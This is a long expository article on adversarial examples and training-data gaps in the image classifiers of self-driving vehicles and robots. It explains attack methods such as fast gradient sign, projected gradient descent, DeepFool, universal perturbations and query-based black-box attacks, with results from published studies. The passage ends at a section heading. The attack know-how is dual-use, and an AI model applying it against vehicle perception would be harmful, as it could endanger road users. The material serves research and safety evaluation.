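# Adversarial examples and training-data voids in the image classifiers of vehicles and robots

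## How a vehicle or robot turns images into an estimate of the world

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a name from a fixed list, such as pedestrian, cyclist or stop sign. In today's vehicles and mobile robots it is usually a neural network. Engineers let the network adjust its internal numbers, often millions of them, until it names most of a large collection of labelled pictures correctly, rather than writing the rules themselves. This works very well on pictures resembling that collection, but it fails in two well-known ways. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has changed so slightly that a person would hardly notice, yet the network gives it a different name. The network also gives unreliable names, often with a high stated probability, to kinds of things missing from its training pictures, a gap called a data void. Both failures are safety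 problems because vehicles and robots act on these names.

### What sensors measure and what software must infer

A car is driving at 40 km/h along a street lined with parked vans. Forty metres ahead, a small figure stands half hidden between two of them. Further on is a stop sign, and past it a road crew has just poured concrete in the right-hand lane.

A car's camera measures only light. A colour picture of 800 by 600 pixels is a block of 800 × 600 × 3 whole numbers between 0 and 255, about 1.4 million in all, with one number per pixel for each of red, green and blue (Krishna, 2026). Some vehicles also carry other sensors. Waymo's robotaxis combine 17-megapixel cameras with lidar, which uses laser beams to build a cloud of points at measured distances, and radar, which tracks how far away things are and how fast they move (Waymo, 2026).

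Software has to infer labels such as "child", "stop" or "passable" from these readings. The lidar can establish that something about a metre tall stands 40 metres away, which could be a child or a bin. Wet concrete can be as flat as dry concrete, so flatness alone doesn't establish that a surface is passable. Roboticists call this inference task state estimation. The textbook *Probabilistic Robotics* (Thrun et al., 2005) defines it as estimating, from sensor data, quantities that are "not directly observable" but can be inferred. The state includes everything about the robot and its surroundings that can affect the future, such as the robot's position and speed and the locations of people nearby. The state estimate is the system's current belief about that state.

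According to a robotics lecture from the University of Washington, a camera image gives colour and texture but is harder to model than a laser scan, which gives geometry. One reason, given in Krishna's lecture, is that all the pixel values change when the viewpoint changes, even if the image shows the same child. Hand-written rules handle this variation badly, so engineers train a network instead.

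### How a classifier works

The *Softmax Regression* chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* starts with a greyscale image two pixels wide and two pixels high, which a computer represents as a list of four numbers. The simplest classifier has four weights for each class, one per pixel. To score a class, it multiplies each pixel by its weight, then adds the products and a constant. A neural network stacks many layers of these weighted sums, with a simple non-linear step between layers, such as setting negative values to zero. The last layer produces the class scores.

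Scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. A formula called softmax turns them into probabilities. If zₖ is the score of class k, then

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where exp(z) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power z, and the sum runs over all the classes. Every result lies between zero and one, and together they add up to one.

Suppose a classifier has three classes and receives a clear picture of the child, then one of a mattress that has fallen off a lorry. The scores here are invented, but any softmax would do the same arithmetic on them.

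| Class | Score, child | Probability | Score, mattress | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 4 | 0.844 | 1 | 0.844 |
| Cyclist | 2 | 0.114 | −1 | 0.114 |
| Vehicle | 1 | 0.042 | −2 | 0.042 |

The mattress scores three points lower on every class, so by the network's own weights it looks much less like anything on the list. The probabilities are unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between the class scores. Softmax divides all the probability among the listed classes, whatever the input. Even three equal scores would give a third to each, with nothing left for "none of these". Engineers can add an "other" class, but the network learns that class only from the examples it is given.

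A classifier's confidence is the probability it assigns to the class it chooses. Dive into Deep Learning explains that designers want this number because later decisions can weigh it against how serious a mistake would be. That works only if the confidence is calibrated, so that, for example, about 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence are right. Engineers can check calibration on pictures like those in the training set, but the result is weak evidence of calibration on objects missing from that set, such as mattresses.

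Training needs a single measure of how wrong an answer was, usually the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. For the child in the table, the loss is 0.17. If the figure had been a cyclist, the loss for the same output would have been 2.17. The training program then computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each weight increases, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient with respect to each class score is the probability minus one for the correct class and the probability itself for the others. For the child, these values are −0.156, +0.114 and +0.042, so the step raises the pedestrian score and lowers the other two. The program repeats this over the whole collection many times.

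Training rewards the network only for its answers on the pictures in the collection, so it does not directly determine how the network behaves on other pictures. The calculation used to adjust the weights can also be applied to the pixels while the weights are held fixed. Many attacks start with this calculation, which shows whether to raise or lower each pixel's value to increase the loss.

### Classification, detection and segmentation

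A classifier in the strict sense gives one label to a whole image, which is of limited use for a street scene with a child, two vans and a sign. Stanford course slides by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026) compare classification with three related tasks. Object detection gives each of several objects a label and a position, usually as a box. Semantic segmentation labels every pixel ("grass", "cat", "sky") without distinguishing one cat from another, and instance segmentation gives each object its own outline.

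For driving, the two tasks that matter most are probably detection and drivable-area segmentation. In *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?*, Liao, Yan and colleagues describe the latter as finding the parts of the picture where the vehicle can safely travel. In the street scene, detection should put a box labelled "pedestrian" around the figure between the vans, and segmentation should leave the wet concrete out of the drivable area. Researchers score both by intersection over union, a measure of overlap that divides the area shared by the predicted and true regions by the total area they cover. They commonly count a box as correct when this score is at least 0.5. Liao and colleagues tested three models that perform both tasks at once on daytime pictures from BDD100K, a public driving dataset. Without an attack, the models scored between 0.78 and 0.83 for detection (mean average precision, which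 accounts for both missed objects and false alarms) and between 0.91 and 0.92 for drivable-area overlap.

Each of these tasks includes a classifier, applied to every box or every pixel. Detectors can often mark a region as empty, using either a background class or a separate score for whether an object is present. The detector may then give the mattress no box, which is hardly safer than a wrong label for a car driving towards it.

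### From label to steering wheel

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical chain of modules. Sensing collects the raw data, and localisation works out where the vehicle is, often using a detailed map. Perception detects and classifies objects, marks the drivable area, and estimates the positions and speeds of other road users. Prediction forecasts where those road users will go over the next several seconds. Planning picks a safe and comfortable path, and control converts it into steering, throttle and braking.

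A tracker usually operates between the analysis of single images and prediction. It links the box in this frame to the box in the last one, so that the system treats them as the same child over time. Many trackers use some version of the Bayes filter, which starts with a belief, shifts it to allow for motion, then adjusts it according to how probable the new measurement would be in each possible state. Thrun and colleagues illustrate the filter with a robot that starts with no information about its position in a corridor with three identical doors. When it observes a door, its belief forms three peaks, one at each door. After it moves and observes another door, most of the probability is concentrated in one place. The robot also keeps a small probability for places away from any door, because it might have detected a door by mistake. "Door" is a label that the robot has inferred, so the filter's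 accuracy depends on how well it estimates the frequency of labeling errors.

In the street scene, much of what the car does next depends on the object's label. If the label is "pedestrian", the prediction stage has to allow for a step into the road and the planning stage slows the car, whereas if it is "bin", the prediction stage expects the object to stay put.

Many newer systems don't fully separate these steps. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) call a system end-to-end when its developers train the whole path from inputs to driving output for the final driving task. In the narrowest sense, the term means a network that turns camera images into steering commands. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, released in 2024, replaced everything from camera input to vehicle controls with a single network.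 Other designs keep more structure. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) describes models that also learn detection, segmentation and depth, which makes them easier to interpret and more robust than models that go straight from image to action.

Waymo's design is somewhere in between. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model whose parts exchange learned numerical codes, but that also produces explicit objects and road layouts that other software can check. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that a separate layer tests each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Both are the company's descriptions of its own product. *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, from the newsletter Understanding AI, finds part of the design close to what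 Tesla and Wayve, a British developer, describe.

An end-to-end design seems unlikely to escape the two failures. A network that never outputs the word "child" must still respond differently to a child and to a bin, so it still encodes the distinction in its internal numbers, where it is harder to inspect. Nebot and Berrio Perez argue that models trained on the driving of huge fleets handle novel situations better because their training data includes more of them. They also write that a model trained by copying human drivers can perform poorly where examples are "sparse or absent in the dataset", and they propose simulating rare events as a remedy. More data leaves fewer voids, but the people who gather it still cannot list the ones that remain. Guan and colleagues note that once a learned driving policy drifts from what the human drivers did, it can reach situations that are rare in its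 training data, and its errors compound.

### The two failures defined

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model err, though a person would still give the original answer. The best-known case comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They took a photograph that the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled "panda" and shifted its pixel values up or down by 0.007, which changed the label to "gibbon". On the network's number scale, 0.007 matches the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) calls the change unnoticeable.

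Researchers compare such alterations by size, which they mostly measure with one of two norms. For example, a four-pixel image might have the values 100, 150, 200 and 50. One alteration changes the pixels by +3, −3, +3 and −3. Another adds 6 to the third pixel and leaves the rest unchanged.

- The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel. It is 3 for the alteration that touches all four pixels, and 6 for the one that touches a single pixel.
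- The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For the four-pixel alteration that is √(9 + 9 + 9 + 9) = 6. For the single-pixel alteration it is √36, also 6.

So which of two alterations is larger can depend on the norm, and a claim that a classifier withstands changes "up to ε", the perturbation budget, means nothing unless the reader knows which norm it uses. The method behind the panda picture uses the L-infinity norm, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out. The gap between the norms grows with the size of the picture. Changing all 1.4 million numbers of an 800 by 600 colour image by 3 still gives an L-infinity norm of 3, but an L2 norm of 3,600.

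Neither norm measures what a person would notice. Brightening a whole photograph slightly produces a large L2 norm, but anyone would read the picture the same way. A small sticker on a stop sign can produce a large L-infinity norm by turning a few pixels from white to black, but a driver would still stop.

A data void is a kind of object, a condition, or a combination of these that the system can encounter in use but that is missing or rare in its training data. It can cause errors without an attacker. Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire in the road ahead. The lane beside it may be physically clear, and lidar would measure it as clear, but the car should turn round or take another route. A system trained on data without burning vehicles has had no chance to learn this. Waymo adds a model trained with Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, hoping that broad knowledge of the world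 will cover what driving data leave out. Missing combinations are harder to foresee than missing single objects. For example, a dataset may contain many images of children and many of snow, but almost none of children in snow.

### Why a wrong label is unlike sensor noise

Engineers' usual methods for handling imperfect sensors rely on errors being modest in size and unrelated from one reading to the next, so they may not correct for a classifier's mistakes. If a lidar's distance readings scatter independently around the true value by 10 cm, the average of 25 readings scatters by only 2 cm. Fox's *Bayesian Filtering* lists independent noise and a perfect model among the assumptions of the standard filter.

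A wrong label can break these assumptions in several ways at once. A position can be wrong by 10 cm, but a label has no such small errors, and labelling a child "bin" changes the forecast completely. Low confidence doesn't reliably reveal the mistake either. Goodfellow and colleagues altered pictures of handwritten digits, allowing much larger pixel changes than in the panda example but leaving the digits readable to people. One network misclassified 89.4% of them with an average confidence of 97.6%. Software that gives less weight to doubtful labels would have accepted most of those errors.

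The error can also persist, because its cause often stays in view. *The missing link* (2021), a paper on how to argue that a perception system is safe enough, considers a car that turns left across traffic and repeatedly misjudges the position, and therefore the speed, of an oncoming vehicle. The paper allows the misjudgements to be treated as independent if rain or snow causes them. But if the cause is the way the oncoming car's surface reflects, the same problem recurs in every frame. The sticker on a sign and the burning vehicle cause this second kind of error. A filter built for independent noise counts twenty-five such frames as twenty-five separate pieces of evidence, although together they provide little more information than one.

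## Small changes to digital images that alter the classifier's answer

Most of what researchers know about adversarial examples comes from experiments on image files. The experimenter takes a picture that a network classifies correctly, edits its pixel values with a program, and runs the network on the edited image.

### The search for the smallest change

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, turned this into a minimisation problem. Take an image x with pixel values between 0 and 1, and pick any label l that the network f does not give it. Then find the change r that

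minimises ‖r‖₂, subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

where m is the number of pixel values. The first condition makes the network give the chosen wrong label, and the second keeps the result a legal picture. An exact solution is generally out of reach, so they approximated one. Their program minimised c·|r| + loss(x + r, l), where the loss is small when the network answers l and the constant c sets how much the size of the change counts against that. It searched over c for a small change that still produced the label.

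The researchers looked for adversarial examples in three groups of networks. The first group classified handwritten digits from MNIST, a collection of images 28 pixels square, and included linear classifiers as well as networks with hidden layers. The second was AlexNet, which classifies photographs from the large labelled collection ImageNet. The third was QuocNet, a network of about a billion weights that had learned from some ten million unlabelled YouTube images, to which the researchers added a classifier for "car". For every network and every image they tried, they found an adversarial example that was hard to tell from the original by eye.

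The average distortion across 64 adversarial examples for AlexNet was 0.0065. Distortion is the square root of the mean squared change per pixel value, so 0.0065 corresponds to about 1.7 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. AlexNet classified all the published altered photographs, which were chosen at random, as "ostrich".

Szegedy and colleagues found that small adversarial changes to MNIST images confused a classifier more than much larger random noise did. When they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range from black to white, people could hardly read the digits, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes with a distortion of about 0.06, one sixteenth as large, reduced its accuracy to 0%. The small size of these changes is more surprising than the 0%, because the search continued until the classifier got each image wrong.

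### How unevenly the examples transfer

Szegedy and colleagues then fed the examples made for one MNIST model to the others. The table gives the error rates, in percent, for five of their six models. The two linear classifiers differ in how heavily training penalised large weights, and the autoencoder is a network that first learned to compress the digits. The top row gives each model's error rate on unaltered training images.

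| Examples made for | Distortion | Linear, light penalty | Linear, heavy penalty | Network 100-100 | Network 200-200 | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (unaltered images) | 0 | 6.7 | 21.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Linear, light penalty | 0.062 | 100 | 22.7 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| Linear, heavy penalty | 0.14 | 71.9 | 100 | 48.1 | 47.0 | 34.4 |
| Network 100-100 | 0.058 | 28.9 | 21.1 | 100 | 6.6 | 2.0 |
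| Network 200-200 | 0.065 | 38.2 | 23.8 | 20.3 | 100 | 2.7 |
| Autoencoder | 0.086 | 23.4 | 24.8 | 9.4 | 6.6 | 100 |

Some of these figures show hardly any transfer. The heavily penalised linear model misclassifies 22.7% of the examples made for the lightly penalised one, but it also misclassifies 21.2% of ordinary digits. Transfer isn't symmetric either. Examples made for the larger network fool the smaller one 20.3% of the time, against 6.6% in the other direction. The examples that transfer best have by far the largest distortion, 0.14, but size alone can't explain their success, because Gaussian noise of 0.3 caused only 5.0% and 4.3% errors on the two networks.

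In a second experiment, Szegedy and colleagues tested whether the examples depend on a particular set of training images. They split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained networks on each. Examples made for a network trained on the first half fooled a network of the same design trained on the second half 5.9% of the time, compared with 2.4% for plain noise of similar size. When they enlarged the same changes to a distortion of 0.1, the rate rose to 43%, while the rate for noise of that size stayed below 3%. Separately trained networks therefore share some weaknesses, but an attacker who relies on this probably has to make larger changes.

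### Many small pushes in the same direction

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect with the score of a linear classifier, the weighted sum Σwᵢxᵢ of the pixel values, or w·x for short. If an attacker adds a change η, the score becomes

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

so the attacker controls the term w·η. Under an L-infinity budget, no pixel value may move by more than ε. The best choice is then to move every value by the full ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative: η = ε·sign(w). Every product now pushes the same way, and the score rises by ε·Σ|wᵢ|. With n pixel values and an average weight size of m, that equals ε·m·n.

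A common input size for ImageNet networks is 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 values. If every weight has size m = 0.01 and each value changes by ε = 2/255, two steps of an 8-bit picture, the aligned change moves the score by 0.00784 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 11.8. If the changes have the same size but random signs, most of their effects cancel, so the expected movement is zero and the standard deviation is ε·m·√n, about 0.03. The aligned change moves the score by 388 times that standard deviation, though both changes have the same L-infinity and L2 norms.

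If a classifier scored "pedestrian" two points above "cyclist", the aligned change would shift the difference by many times that lead. The arithmetic is the same as before, but it uses the differences between the two classes' weights. The aligned change is √n times larger than the random one, where n is the number of input values, so the ratio grows with the resolution of the picture. Testing a network with random noise is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour under attack.

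A real network isn't one linear score. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it is close enough to one near any given picture, and replaced the weights with the gradient of the loss J with respect to the pixels:

η = ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here θ is the network's weights and y is the correct label. They named this the fast gradient sign method. It computes one gradient and takes one step. The method is exact for linear classifiers, and on one that separated threes from sevens, a budget of 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a budget of 0.1 made a deeper network misclassify 87.15% of the images, with an average confidence of 96.6% in the wrong labels.

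The single step has the weakness that a larger budget barely helps the attacker. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) gives an error rate of 63 to 69% for the method on ImageNet, for budgets from 2 to 32 pixel steps. Presumably the gradient at the original picture is a poor guide further away. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports direct measurements that contradict the linear assumption, showing that networks are less linear along the attack direction than along random ones.

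### Taking many steps

The usual remedy is projected gradient descent, which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made the standard attack.

1. Start at a random picture inside the budget, so that each pixel value is somewhere within ε of its original.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of the current picture.
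3. Move each pixel value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Return any value that has gone more than ε from the original, or outside the legal range, to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then perhaps start again from other random points.

In symbols, xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α·sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y))), where Π is the projection and L is the loss. With a budget of 8 and a step of 2, a pixel whose original value is 100 might start at 103 and rise to 105, 107 and then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. If the gradient at that pixel changes sign after the other pixels change, the value falls again, which cannot happen with the one-step method.

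Attacks that take more gradient steps can fool a classifier more often. Mądry and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained on attacked images to make it resistant. It classified 87.3% of ordinary test images correctly. When the attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale, accuracy fell to 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step, to 50.0% under seven steps of projected gradient descent, and to 45.8% under twenty. For a few test images, they also restarted projected gradient descent from 100,000 random points and found that the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better.

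### The nearest boundary, and one change for every picture

A fixed budget answers one question: does the network fail within ε? Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, went back to the question of Szegedy and colleagues, namely how small a change is enough. For a linear classifier with two classes, whose score f(x) is positive for one class and negative for the other, the answer is a formula. The nearest point of the boundary lies straight along the weights, and the change that reaches it is

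r = −f(x)·w / ‖w‖²

In the example with 150,528 weights of size 0.01, a lead of two points vanishes when every pixel value moves by about a third of one 8-bit step. An image file can't store a third of a step, but changing a third of the values by one whole step has the same effect.

For a deep network, DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current picture, moves the picture to the nearest boundary with another class, and repeats until the label changes. It then enlarges the total change by 2% to push the picture across the boundary. On GoogLeNet, the network in the panda example, the resulting changes averaged 0.19% of the image's own L2 norm, against 4.7% for the fast gradient sign method. This comparison somewhat favours DeepFool because it measures size in the L2 norm, while the fast gradient sign method limits the L-infinity norm. The search by Szegedy and colleagues also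 minimises the L2 norm, and on one CIFAR-10 network DeepFool found changes of nearly the same size (2.3% against 2.4%) in about one second per image instead of more than fifty.

These attacks all compute a new change for each picture, which would make it harder to attack a vehicle whose camera delivers a stream of frames. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked instead for one pattern that changes the label of most pictures. Their program starts with an empty pattern and goes through a set of images. Whenever the current pattern fails to change an image's label, the program uses DeepFool to find the smallest addition that would, adds it, and shrinks the pattern back into the budget.

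"Universal Adversarial Perturbations" describes patterns computed from 10,000 ImageNet training images, with each pixel value changed by at most 10 steps on the 0–255 scale. Adding the patterns to 50,000 images not used to compute them changed 78 to 94% of the labels, depending on which of six networks was tested. This fooling rate is a slightly looser measure than an attack success rate, because it also counts images the network had already mislabelled. A pattern made for one network changed between 39% and 74% of the labels on the other five.

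### Attacks without access to the network

The gradient attacks are white-box attacks, since they need the network's weights. A black-box attacker can get round this in two ways.

One method is transfer, in which the attacker builds or finds a stand-in network, attacks it, and hopes the resulting images also fool the target. How well this works depends on the stand-in. The attack-resistant CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 50.0% of images correctly when the attack used seven steps of projected gradient descent on the network itself, and 64.2% when it used an independently trained copy. When the copy had trained only on ordinary images, accuracy was 86.0%, close to the 87.3% without any attack.

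An attacker without access to the network's weights can also query it with slightly altered pictures and read the scores it returns. The Square Attack does this by trying random changes and keeping those that bring the classifier closer to an error, without using gradients. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) allowed it 5,000 queries per image. A CIFAR-10 model by Mądry and colleagues still classified 53.1% of images correctly under this attack, compared with 44.3% under the best white-box attack. Lack of access to the weights therefore makes the attack only somewhat less effective, provided that the attacker can make thousands of queries and see the scores.

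### Object detectors

*Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024) describes object detectors, which vehicles rely on, as much harder to attack than classifiers, because a detector learns locations and object confidence together and trains on several losses at once.

*Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations for Object Detection* (2026) reports tests of Faster R-CNN, a widely used object detector, on the PascalVOC photographs. The model had a modified output layer designed to help reveal attacks. Some attacks made objects vanish, some invented objects, and some swapped labels. All of them cut detection performance substantially when changes were limited to 2 or less, presumably in pixel steps, and brought it to nearly 0% of its normal level at limits of 4 or more. Ordinary disturbances did no harm at strengths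 up to 2, which matches the contrast between attacks and noise that Szegedy and colleagues saw on digits. As the vanishing attack grows stronger, the detector becomes more confident that it is looking at background, so a check that examines the detected objects has less to examine.

### Why a failed attack proves nothing

*RobustBench* (2020), a public benchmark, defines robust accuracy as the share of test images that a classifier gets right under every allowed perturbation. If each pixel value can change by up to 8 steps in either direction, it can take up to 17 values, and a small CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so there are too many combinations to test. Researchers instead run attacks and count the images that the classifier still gets right.

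When an attack fails, an adversarial example may still exist that the search didn't find with those settings. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and a weak attack can make it too high. For example, the developers' evaluation code for adversarial logit pairing, a training method from 2018, ran projected gradient descent for 20 steps. *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) describes a rerun with up to 1,000 steps and a budget of 16, which reduced the network's accuracy to 0.6%. The training method had slowed the search without removing the errors.

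More steps don't always help, because some networks give the attack no gradient to follow. Suppose a network correctly classifies a pedestrian, with scores of 4 for pedestrian, 2 for cyclist and 1 for vehicle. Multiplying all the network's scores by 100 leaves every answer the same, but the pedestrian probability is now so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to exactly 1. The gradient for the pedestrian score is that probability minus one, so it becomes zero. The gradients for the other scores also become zero, and an attack that follows them makes no progress.

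Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to avoid such traps without anyone having to tune it. It runs four attacks. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that set their own step size, starting with large steps and halving them when progress stalls. The first uses the cross-entropy loss. The second uses a loss based on a ratio of score differences, which in its simplest form is

−(z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

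where z_y is the correct class's score and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. For scores of 4, 2 and 1 it gives −2/3, and for 400, 200 and 100 it gives −2/3 again, so rescaling can't hide the gradient. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label, much as DeepFool does. The fourth is the Square Attack. An image counts as correct only if it survives all four.

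AutoAttack measured a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported for 48 of 49 models from published defence papers, and the exception differed by 0.03 percentage points. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. One CIFAR-10 model kept 89.48% accuracy under the first attack and 0% under the second. The Square Attack, which doesn't use the model's weights, left it at 35.82%. That result alone was reason for suspicion, because an attack without the weights should far outperform a white-box attack, which has them, only if the white-box attack is broken. The checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) includes a similar test, which is to try at least 10,000 random noise patterns per image and check that they succeed less often than the white-box attack.

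Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test, not the strongest possible attack. A network that withstands it may still be fooled by another attack, and only a mathematical proof can rule that out.

### Do small budgets matter?

The attacks described so far require an attacker to change the image data between the camera and the network. On a car, this would require access to the vehicle's computer or data link, and someone with that access may have simpler ways to cause a crash. Printed and projected attacks don't need this access, but they have to work as distance, angle and light change. The digital experiments show that very small changes to ordinary images can make a classifier answer wrongly, but they can't show how often anyone could produce such an image on a road.

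Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, also questioned why a real attacker would keep the change small. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning, works in any light, and already happens by accident. They looked for a real system in which an attacker would need an unnoticeable change and found no compelling example. They also noted that shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is nearly invisible but usually counts as a large change in any norm.

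Gilmer and colleagues describe a test set attack, in which the attacker changes nothing and waits for an ordinary picture that the network gets wrong. Many defences against small changes raise the error rate on ordinary pictures, which makes this attack easier. Gilmer and colleagues doubted that anyone should want a stop sign classifier that resists invisible edits but misreads more real signs.

This criticism seems right for defences sold as security, but it carries less weight against small budgets as a test of what a network has learned. A small budget isolates cases where the network's answer changes but a person's would not. This excludes a knocked-down sign, which a human driver would miss too. If no change below ε can alter what a picture shows, the original label holds for every picture within the budget, so nobody has to label millions of altered images by hand. Gilmer and colleagues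 acknowledge this, writing that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy meant the small-budget problem as an easily scored toy problem whose solution might carry over to harder ones.

Goodfellow also co-wrote the critique, but he dissented from parts of it in the text. He argued that the error rate on a standard test set is a poor guide to security, because security also depends on whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. The fast gradient sign method finds such errors almost every time it is used. He also defended research on small changes as basic research that might later be relevant to security.

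Defences against small changes have so far carried over poorly to other kinds of change. At the time of Gilmer and colleagues' tests, nobody had broken the MNIST defence of Mądry and colleagues within its L-infinity limit, which caps the change to each pixel. Gilmer and colleagues let the attacker change only the background, by any amount, so that each digit stayed plainly readable, and the network's accuracy fell to 0%. They also drew a single line across the digit at a random angle, without looking at the network's weights, and it took a median of six tries to cause a mistake.

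## Tests of classifiers on objects and conditions missing from the training data

A network can fail as badly on an unaltered picture as on an altered one. Researchers study such failures by collecting or generating pictures of a kind that the training data lack and counting the errors. They have tested roughly four kinds of data void.

- An unknown class is a type of object that isn't on the network's list, such as the mattress on the road.
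- A known object may turn up in a pose or place that the training pictures don't show, such as a school bus lying on its side.
- Everything in the scene may be familiar except the conditions, such as smoke or a low sun shining into the lens.
- Familiar things may come together in a rare combination, such as children in snow.

None of the network's labels fits the mattress, so ideally the network would report that it has no label for it. The overturned bus does have a correct label, and Alcorn, Li and colleagues argue in *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018) that a network should give it. They add that a car can't simply reject an unknown object, because it has to estimate some of the object's properties to limit the damage.

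### Pictures that resemble nothing

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, tested the extreme case of an unknown class by searching for pictures in which a person would see no object but which a network would name with high confidence. Their program kept the highest-scoring picture found so far for each class. It repeatedly made random changes to a copy of one of these pictures and ran the network on the result. If the new picture scored higher for any class than that class's current picture, the program replaced the current picture with the new one.

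The program stored pictures in two ways. One was a list of pixel values, which produced images resembling television static. The other was a small formula that computed each pixel's colour from its position, which produced patterns with symmetry and repetition.

On a network with a 0.94% error rate on MNIST digits, both versions reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 rounds. AlexNet, trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, was harder to fool with static. Its median confidence was 21.59% after 20,000 rounds, although 45 of the 1,000 classes had an image that scored at least 99%. With the regular patterns, the median reached 88.11% after 5,000 rounds.

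The patterns shared features with the objects they were classified as. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. Many pictures repeated one element, and erasing some of the copies often lowered the network's confidence a little. The network seems to have responded to local features that set a class apart, and their arrangement seems to have had little effect.

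Nguyen and colleagues tried adding a class for such pictures and retraining. They did this 15 times in a row with the MNIST network, and each time the program found new pictures that scored 99.99%. On ImageNet, one round of retraining cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. But when given 70 patterns that people had bred, using the same kind of formula, to look like recognisable things, the retrained network put 45 of them in the new class. It had learned the style of the pattern generator, which does not help it with unfamiliar objects such as a mattress.

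The experiment shows that a classifier can have high confidence in its label for a picture that looks nothing like its training pictures. Theorists later proved that one common type of network gives labels with near-total confidence when inputs are far enough from its training data. The experiment can't show how often such confident errors occur in use, because the program searched hard for these pictures and nobody will meet them on a road.

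### Familiar objects in strange poses

Alcorn and colleagues looked for classifier failures on objects that belong on a road. They bought about 100 three-dimensional computer models and kept the 30 best, of which 20 were vehicles and the rest were street items such as traffic lights. The ImageNet network Inception-v3 correctly classified 83.23% of the images when shown 36 ordinary views of each object. This was slightly better than its 77.45% accuracy on real ImageNet photographs, so computer rendering alone did not make the objects harder to recognize.

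The researchers then rotated each object at random in all directions and moved it around the camera's field of view. For the median object, the network classified 3.09% of the pictures correctly. Changing the light from bright to dark made little difference.

Random sampling gives an upside-down bus the same weight as an upright one and includes distances at which the object looks small, so that figure isn't an error rate for driving. In a second test, closer to what a moving camera records, Alcorn and colleagues started from poses that the network had classified correctly and changed one quantity at a time. The smallest change that caused an error was typically about 8 degrees of pitch, 9 of roll or 10 of yaw. However, the starting poses came from the random sample, so many may already have been close to an error.

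They offered two explanations. The training pictures may lack strange angles because people photograph things from typical ones, or the network may be fragile even near poses it has often seen. Only the first is a data void, and the small angles in the second test suggest that it doesn't fully explain the errors.

The researchers also reported that the errors transferred almost perfectly to AlexNet, which misclassified 99.9% of the poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with at least 90% confidence. But AlexNet also misclassified 99.67% of random poses of these objects, so the 99.9% rate is weak evidence of transfer. The result for YOLOv3, an object detector trained on different photographs, is more informative. It misclassified 75.5% of the poses of the 13 objects it could be tested on.

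As in the experiment with meaningless pictures, retraining did little to prevent errors on new examples. The researchers added misclassified poses of the 30 objects to AlexNet's ImageNet training pictures. Its error rate on random poses of those objects then fell from 99.67% to 6.7%, but on seven other objects from the same classes it fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%.

### New photographs of the same classes

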